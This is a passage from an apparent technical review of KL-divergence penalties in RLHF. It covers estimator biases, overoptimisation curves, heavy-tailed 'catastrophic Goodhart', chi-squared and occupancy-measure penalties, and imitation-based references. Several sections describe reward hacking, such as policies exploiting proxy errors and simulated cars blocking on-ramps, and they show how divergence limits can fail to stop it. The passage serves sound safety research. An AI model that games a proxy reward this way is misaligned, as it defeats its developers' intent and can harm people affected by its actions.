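Under the formula for P*, small steps add up quickly. Suppose a developer trains the A, B and C model to its optimum at β = 5, makes the result the new reference and repeats. Each round multiplies each probability by e^(r/5) before rescaling. After five rounds, C has a probability of 56%, the same as after one round at β = 1. After ten rounds, C has a probability of 99.3% and the model is 4.5 nats from the original reference, although no single round moved it more than 0.12 nats.

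Under the rule for bell curves from *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, described earlier, divergence grows with the square of the number of equal steps taken in one direction, so 100 steps of 0.005 nats add up to 50 nats. If the steps went in random directions, the average total would be only 0.5 nats. Training on an unchanging reward tends to push a policy the same way each time, so it is safer to plan for 50 nats. With that much divergence allowed, a policy could produce a harm in every reply even if the original reference produced it only once in 10²¹ replies.

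Moving the reference during training has good engineering reasons. In large training runs, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers usually come from a slightly outdated version. Zhang uses that outdated version as the reference, which keeps updates close to the policy that produced the data and avoids storing a separate reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average as the reference, which follows the model more slowly. Neither choice limits the total distance from the model that people originally accepted, so a specification that relies on that model needs a separate measurement of the distance from it.

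Milosevic and colleagues build safety into the trust region by adding a term to the divergence that becomes infinite as the policy's expected cost approaches a set limit. In theory, every permitted step therefore leads to a safe policy. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the costs, and the policy sometimes exceeds the limit. The algorithm then concentrates on reducing the cost until the policy is safe again. In simulated tasks, the method broke the limits less than common alternatives while earning competitive rewards. It still requires someone to define harm through a cost function.

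### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training software uses texts the model generates to estimate the divergence. The simplest estimator, k1, averages their log ratios, as in the earlier examples. It is unbiased, but it can be negative in a small sample.

John Schulman, one of the developers of TRPO and PPO, described alternatives in a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. One of them, k2, takes half the square of the log ratio. It is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. The other, k3, adds a correction to the log ratio:

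k3 = ln(P/Q) + Q/P − 1

The correction Q/P − 1 averages zero over the system's outputs, provided the system can produce everything that the reference can, so k3 has the right average. It is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1. For the medical chatbot from earlier, whose true divergence is 0.0851 nats, the three estimators give these values:

| Estimator | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Average | Standard deviation |
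| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0.0851 | 0.391 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.0801 | 0.054 |
| k3 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.0851 | 0.076 |

Here k3 needs only about a twenty-fifth as many samples as k1 for the same precision, but it can fail badly when the model has almost stopped doing something that the reference often does. The model in the earlier example used a certain solution method once in a million attempts, although its reference used it 10% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.105 nats. A sample of 10,000 attempts will usually not contain that method, and k3 then gives 0.005 nats, about a twentieth of the true value. If the method appears once, Q/P is 100,000 for that attempt and the k3 estimate jumps to about 10 nats. The plain log ratio, k1, is roughly right in both cases.

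In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found this problem in a real model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the original on 512 prompts, with 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per estimate, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the version of k3 for whole texts averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The rare samples responsible for this spread were mostly negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the new one hardly ever did. In theory k3 has no bias, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability.

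Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses the chain rule described earlier to add up the exact next-token divergences at each position in the sampled texts, a technique called Rao-Blackwellization. They prove that the estimate is right on average, is never negative and varies no more than k1. In the film review test, its standard deviation was 0.11. Without this technique, that improvement would take about twice as many samples. The extra arithmetic takes little computation compared with running the models.

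The new estimator also improved training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with it and 18 with k1, using various penalty weights. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the benefit may differ in size for larger models, but the proofs apply to any language model.

Exact next-token calculations also count rare outputs that sampling usually misses. Suppose that at some point in a reply the system gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives it one in a billion. Sampling at that point will almost always produce a different token, but the exact calculation still includes the dangerous token's contribution of 0.0138 nats.

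A KL penalty can't act directly on replies that training never samples. If training samples 1,000 replies at each of 250 steps, a kind of reply with a probability of one in a million has only a 22% chance of appearing during the whole run. This helps explain why a reverse KL penalty does so little to restore behaviour that a model has already lost.

### Correct values, wrong gradients

To reduce the divergence, training needs its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Adjusting them affects an estimator's average in two ways, by changing the estimator's value for each output and by changing how often the model produces that output. Automatic differentiation of a loss that contains the estimator captures only the first effect, because it treats the sampled outputs as fixed.

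For k1 this is fatal. The reference doesn't change during training, so the gradient of ln(P/Q) is the gradient of ln P. Its average over the system's outputs is

Σ P(y) × ∇ ln P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The software reports the divergence correctly, but on average the penalty doesn't pull the model toward the reference at all. It only adds noise. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem, because the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes outputs with a high log ratio less likely.

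In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with penalty weights between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
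| k3 | Loss | That of the forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO uses the k3 estimator in the loss. The gradient of this term is that of the forward KL between the next-token distributions, so a developer who documents a reverse KL penalty may be training with something closer to a forward one. Using k3 in the loss worked reasonably well, but using k1 in the reward worked better. At a weight of 0.05, k1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions relative to k3 in the loss, and Llama's by 16% and 4%.

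The k2 estimator gives the wrong value for the reverse KL but the right gradient, the opposite of k1. It is half the squared log ratio, so its gradient is the log ratio times the gradient of ln P. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that this averages to the gradient of the reverse KL. The result holds for a single token with the preceding text fixed. It leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, which k1 includes when it is used in the reward.

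*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. It notes that this gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an outdated version of the model, although usually less than the alternatives. The documentation for k3 in PyTorch, a machine learning library, also warns that if the tokens didn't come from the distribution the function assumes, the result is still positive but estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

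The best choice may depend on the type of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one at a time. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero as the policy drifted. With k3, the gradients spiked, and only k2 trained stably. Shah and colleagues had stable runs with k3, but they applied it to single tokens. The ratio Q/P can be enormous for a whole sequence.

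The divergence on a chart can be correct even if the penalty did nothing to control it. An auditor should therefore check where in training the penalty was applied, as well as how large it was.

### What recent training recipes do

Published recipes differ in how they apply the KL penalty and in whether they use one at all. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO puts the k3 estimator in the loss, while two other common algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, put the k1 estimator in the reward. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, the robot controllers trained with PPO use a penalty weight of only 0.005, and the other two training methods have no such penalty.

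Some training recipes omit the KL penalty. Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, cites DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, as an example. The DAPO paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length is bound to move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the policy has to stay near the texts a learned reward model was trained on, because the reward model is reliable only for similar texts, whereas a program that checks mathematical answers works equally well on any text. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

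Experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support this view. With both of the stable arrangements, lighter penalties gave higher scores in mathematics. But a penalty helped when they trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with samples that lagged well behind the current model. Training was unstable without a penalty and became stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, at a weight of only 0.005. The penalty was used there to keep training from breaking down, not to preserve the original model's behaviour.

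As a compromise, the developer can keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a recent version of the model. Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The drawback is the accumulation described above, since after each reset the penalty no longer counts the divergence so far.

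The reasons for dropping the penalty rest mostly on test scores in mathematics, coding and similar tasks, where the starting model's behavior has little value in itself. They don't apply to a model whose reference has passed safety tests.

A developer can also vary the penalty by domain. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes correcting the k3 estimator for outdated samples and using different penalty strengths in different domains. According to the report, a weak penalty or none sometimes works best for mathematics. A specification for a model trained this way therefore needs a separate divergence measurement for each domain.

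## What happens when the reward being optimised is wrong

Developers add a KL penalty mainly because they don't fully trust the proxy reward. Training raises the proxy, and the true reward rises with it only where the two agree.

### Replacing the human judges with a model

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

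The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The usual name for this decline is overoptimisation. Two simple curves fit the gold reward, both in terms of d, the square root of D(P‖Q):

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Taking the square root of the divergence gives a rough measure of distance.

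The curves imply that with best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's d, which is four times its divergence. If the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, the model is no better than the reference at 16 nats and worse beyond that. With reinforcement learning, the gain reaches zero at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's divergence.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from runs with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

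Larger proxy models produced higher peaks in the gold reward. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one hardly changed the divergence at which the gold reward peaked.

For a given divergence, models trained with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a divergence budget protects the true reward only if the developer sets it below the divergence at which that reward peaks, and a developer without a gold model can't tell where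 the peak is.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar hump for direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, all of which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results well.

### Why the true reward turns down

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so on average the true reward rises by only a fraction of each proxy gain, equal to its share of the proxy's variance. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy, but it keeps rising.

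Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length in itself. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

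Collecting new comparisons during training should help, because the proxy is then trained on the kinds of answers the model now gives. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model at each, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test.

Their experiment does not address the possibility that the gold model itself differs from what people want, or that a capable system deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak for such manipulation and cautioned against extrapolating the curves to stronger ones.

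### How much true reward a budget can buy

When rewards follow a bell curve, the best penalised policy gains σ√(2D), as the previous section noted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that no policy can do better and use this limit to ask how large the divergence budget should be. They start from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the output:

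E_P[ f ] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[ e^f ]

From the solution in the previous section, the penalised objective with β = 1 and reward f equals ln Z minus a divergence, where Z is the average of e^f under the reference distribution. The divergence can't be negative, so the objective is at most ln Z.

Now suppose that the true rewards of the reference's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let f = t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the average of e^f is exactly e^(t²σ²/2). If the system's divergence is at most K nats, the inequality gives

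t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and therefore

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Adding them gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A KL budget of 1 nat can raise the average true reward by at most 1.4 standard deviations, 4 nats by 2.8 and 10 nats by 4.5. This bound is the same however good the reward model is, but only a perfect one reaches it.

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, each answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p, so the data cover about 2pM relevant answers at most. Nothing distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones, because the model treats the rewards of different answers as independent. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of the answers it has data on. The highest of N draws from a bell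 curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. Allowing for prompts with no good known answer, the two limits combine into

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) })

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget K should grow in line with ln(pM). A much smaller budget leaves useful data unused, while a much larger one allows extra divergence that can't increase the true reward and may exploit the proxy's errors.

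If a developer has 300,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the formula gives a budget of about 8.7 nats and caps the gain at 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats to the budget and raise the cap to 4.7. Because p is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for deciding how much to change a budget when the data grow than for choosing the first one.

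To test the effect of the amount of training data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy size, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Curves in ln M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively.

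The slow, logarithmic growth is well supported, though the data from the smallest proxy can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

The evidence for the budget rule is less direct. In the experiment, the best n was chosen using the gold reward, which a developer normally can't see. The formula also predicts only that the gain levels off. Whether it then falls depends on the proxy's errors.

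### Too little information about what people want

Aouad and colleagues warn that overoptimisation could become catastrophic in long-running agents, citing *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). That paper considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. It defines catastrophe relative to two baselines. The first is the best policy anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which may change the world in ways people can't live with. An outcome is catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

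Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × d(V, v)

Here V is the safety threshold and v is slightly above the value reached with an arbitrary goal. The function d is the two-outcome divergence used earlier to bound rare harms, with V and v as the two probabilities. The number a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried. It matters because a list of safe outcomes doesn't help if none is achievable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

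If V = 0.5, v = one in a million and a = one in a billion, the divergence is 6.2 nats, or 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 9 billion comparisons, 30,000 times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. The estimate in Marklund and colleagues for a coding agent is far higher, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

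These totals rest on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout in the next. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, and argues that the requirement stays about as large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But the clusters are still independent of each other, and human preferences have much more structure than this. The theorem shows how a capable optimiser can defeat a thin specification, but it is a poor guide to how many comparisons a real system needs.

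The proposed remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example with a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues use the best uninformed policies as the reference. They prove that if these policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and penalty weight will make the agent do better than the reference on average, however little information the designer can supply. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

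The formula for the best penalised policy shows why this is plausible. When the penalty is very heavy, the average true reward changes by approximately the covariance of the proxy and the true reward under the reference, divided by β. The first small step away from the reference therefore improves the true reward whenever the two rewards are positively correlated under the reference. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right weight, and the paper acknowledges that the same restraint limits how useful the system can become.

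### Rewards with heavy tails

The bound σ√(2K) relied on bell curves, in which extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that no such bound holds if the reward under the reference is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any target average reward, however high, and any positive limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

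Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. Its average reward is 2. A reward above one million has a probability of one in a trillion, and the rewards above that level average two million. Now raise the probability of such rewards to 1 in 10,000 and keep all other proportions the same. This adds 0.0001 × 2,000,000, or about 200, to the average reward. The two-outcome formula gives the divergence:

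0.0001 × ln(0.0001/10⁻¹²) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0018 − 0.0001 = 0.0017 nats

A policy can make the same gain more cheaply by concentrating on even rarer rewards:

| Rewards above | Probability under the reference | New probability | Added to the average | Divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One thousand | 1 in a million | 10% | 200 | 1.06 |
| One million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |
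| One billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million | 200 | 0.0000024 |

With a bell curve, 0.0017 nats would raise the average by at most 0.06 standard deviations.

The general proof uses the same construction. To increase expected reward by c, the policy raises the probability of rewards above t to about c/t. The resulting KL divergence from the reference is at most about c/t times ln(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of such rewards. If q shrinks like e^(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as t and the divergence never falls below a certain level. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. The argument also applies to language models because a model can change the probabilities of whole texts in this way.

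Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into the true utility and an error. If the error has heavy tails and the utility doesn't, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can earn an enormous proxy reward through rare, extreme errors while its utility stays about the same as the reference's. They call this failure to improve utility "catastrophic Goodhart", though a policy this close to the reference may also be no worse than it.

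A divergence limit offers less protection if accidents have heavy-tailed costs. If the cost of the reference's mistakes exceeds t with probability 1/t², a divergence of 0.0017 nats from the reference can add 200 to the expected cost, so even a limit that looks very strict would permit that increase.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, no policy is optimal under the ordinary KL penalty, because the average of e^(r/β) is infinite, so the result depends on the details of training. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes this problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can introduce a new error. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward is capped beyond a certain profit or loss, the system has no incentive to avoid ruinous losses.

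### Light tails and the independence assumption

The theory is much more favourable when both parts of the reward have light tails, since a bounded divergence then limits how far their averages can move. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty becomes weaker. This extends the earlier calculation with bell curves, in which noise reduces every gain but never reverses it.

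Independence is a strong condition, and weaker ones that sound sufficient can fail. In their counterexample, the proxy is right on average for every level of utility, but its errors are large for ordinary answers and zero for exceptional ones. Utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with lucky errors, so selecting for them can't raise the average utility above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

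They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2, a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, though the test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they ran an optimiser to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence scored 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3, and Llama 2 would almost never have written it. Using it in 1% of replies would raise the KL divergence from Llama 2 by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

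This is good evidence that the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to those two models. It is weaker evidence about other rewards, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and rewards such as trading profits are known to have heavy tails. A light-tailed total also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

The light tails are puzzling because light-tailed errors that are independent of utility shouldn't cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers that exploit the proxy also tend to be bad, like the overlong ones described earlier. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that in either case, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has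 worked as well as it has.

### A heavier charge for large ratios

In the middle row of the heavy-tail table, the extreme rewards become 100 million times as likely as under the reference, but KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio, which is 18. The chi-squared divergence, a close relative of the order-2 Rényi divergence, averages the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[ P(y)/Q(y) ] − 1

It is about 10,000 for that row, compared with 0.0017 for the KL divergence. It is also about 10,000 for the other two rows, so moving to rarer rewards no longer lowers the value needed to achieve the gain.

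Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show why this measure suits an uncertain reward model. Suppose the model's squared error averages ε² over the reference's answers. For another policy P, each error counts in proportion to its density ratio, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under P ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²(P‖Q))

If a reward model is accurate on the reference's answers, the chi-squared divergence limits its average error on the policy's answers, but KL divergence does not. Suppose the reward model is wrong by one million on an answer that the reference gives once in a trillion times, and correct on all others. Its average squared error on the reference's answers is 1. A policy that gives that answer once in 10,000 times raises the average error to 100, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0017 nats. The chi-squared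 bound on the average error is also 100.

χPO changes one line of DPO so that it penalises both KL and chi-squared divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this mixed penalty makes no answer more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty alone.

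Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reference that gives an acceptable answer half the time and two rare answers with equal, small probabilities. One rare answer is excellent and the other is bad. With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 0.05% for each rare answer, there is a chance of about 14% that neither appears in the data. The reward model may then confuse them. For β = 0.05, the best policies according to that mistaken reward model are:

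| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 99% |
| Rare and excellent | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and bad | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The KL penalty produces a policy far worse than the reference, while the mixed penalty doubles the reference's true reward. A heavier KL penalty (β = 0.15) would have helped here by reducing the bad answer to 2.6% and raising the true reward to 0.47. Huang and colleagues construct a more complex case in which the KL penalty fails for every choice of β.

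They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often each method won. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

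At the best setting for each method, the difference is too small to be meaningful. χPO's advantage is that a badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage. This is partly because the same β keeps a χPO model much closer to the reference, so a comparison at equal β favours χPO. A developer who can't measure the true reward, and so can't tune β well, still has good reason to want that tolerance.

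### Comparing situations as well as actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same divergence from a different starting point. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that a base policy (their name for the reference) ordinarily encounters and the actions it takes in them. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

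One test case is a simulated motorway with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise it learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

For a correlation of r under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

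with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can estimate everything on the right side except the correlation without access to the true reward, and the correlation only has to hold for the base policy.

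The divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there, with later steps usually counting less. Ordinary KL penalties compare only the actions, given the situation the system is in.

Laidlaw and colleagues simulate an insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so the two look similar in any given situation, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The small divergences at each step add up, as the chain rule implies, but a penalty on the average step doesn't measure the total. The paper proves that almost no penalty that compares only actions can give a general guarantee about the true reward.

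They tested the penalties in five environments: the motorway, a pandemic simulation, the insulin pump, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight. Higher is better. The motorway and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Motorway | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
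| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

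Without a penalty, the true reward fell well below the base policy's in all five environments. A penalty that compared only actions prevented this collapse but brought no real improvement for the pandemic or the insulin pump. Comparing situations as well as actions improved the result in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. For the insulin pump, including situations mattered far more than the choice of divergence. The tomato robot needed both the comparison of situations and the change of divergence.

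The chatbot has no separate entry because it answers a single prompt, so its actions determine everything the penalty could compare. The distinction will matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, since their earlier actions affect the inputs they receive later. For the chatbot, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

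Two practical difficulties remain. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, although they also found that the new penalties worked over a wider range of weights. An occupancy measure is also impossible to calculate exactly for a complex environment. The researchers instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart and estimated the divergence from its output, so the penalty's reliability depends on that network.

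Kwa and colleagues say their theorem also applies to KL divergence between the distributions of situations that policies reach. If a reward has heavy tails over those situations, a policy can make extreme ones more common with almost no increase in divergence, just as it can with texts. Comparing situations detects a gradual drift like the insulin pump's, but making rare extremes more common still adds little to the KL divergence.

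Chi-squared divergence penalises seeking out rare, high rewards much more than KL divergence does, but the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues measures gains in standard deviations, so it applies only when the reward has finite variance. If the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, the average is finite but the variance is not. The chi-squared divergence needed to add 200 to the average then shrinks in proportion to 1/√t as the policy seeks out rewards above a higher t, so a policy that targets sufficiently rare rewards can again achieve this gain with almost no divergence from the reference.

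## When the reference is a learned imitation

The guarantees described so far compare the system with its reference. When the trusted source is a group of people, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate them. The KL limit therefore keeps the system close to the imitator, although the developer wants it to stay close to the people.

### Two small divergences that don't add up

H is the humans' distribution, Q is the imitator's and P is the system's. Training on human examples makes D(H‖Q) small, and the KL limit makes D(P‖Q) small. This doesn't guarantee that P is close to H, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so two towns that each lie within 10 kilometres of a third are at most 20 kilometres apart. Cohen and colleagues show how badly the inequality can fail for KL divergence with an example that has only two outcomes.

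In the chemical plant from earlier, suppose the human operators never recommend disabling the alarm, the imitator recommends it 1% of the time, and the system copies the imitator exactly. Then D(H‖Q) is about 0.01 nats and D(P‖Q) is zero, but D(P‖H) is infinite. The same construction gives an infinite D(P‖H) however small the first two divergences have to be.

The failure doesn't depend on exact zeros. Suppose the operators make the recommendation once in a billion times, and an optimiser uses a budget of 1 nat from the imitator to make it as often as possible. The system then makes it 36% of the time and is 6.8 nats from the operators. Splitting the log ratio shows where the other 5.8 nats come from:

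D(P‖H) = D(P‖Q) + E_P[ ln( Q(y) / H(y) ) ]

The last term measures how much the imitator overestimates the human probabilities, averaged over the system's outputs. Training tests the imitator on human outputs, which rarely include the actions people avoid. Optimising a reward can then push the system towards those actions.

### Probability left on simple behaviours

A better imitator would not necessarily solve the problem. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable model of how the humans behave. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program, so every extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each model predicted the humans' actions, and it predicts with the weighted average of the models.

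Now suppose an event E happens for the first time, which makes it "unprecedented" in the theorem's terms. E can be any condition that a program can check against the history. In one of the paper's examples, E is the condition that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

For any model M in the collection, there is a twin that behaves like M until E happens and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The twin's program is M's program plus instructions for recognising E, calculating the reward and searching for a good policy. If the additions take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times M's weight. The two models make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change that ratio.

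Every model has such a twin, including the most accurate one. Together the twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the reward-seeking policy, written P*. For every sequence of actions y from now on,

Q(y) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × P*(y)

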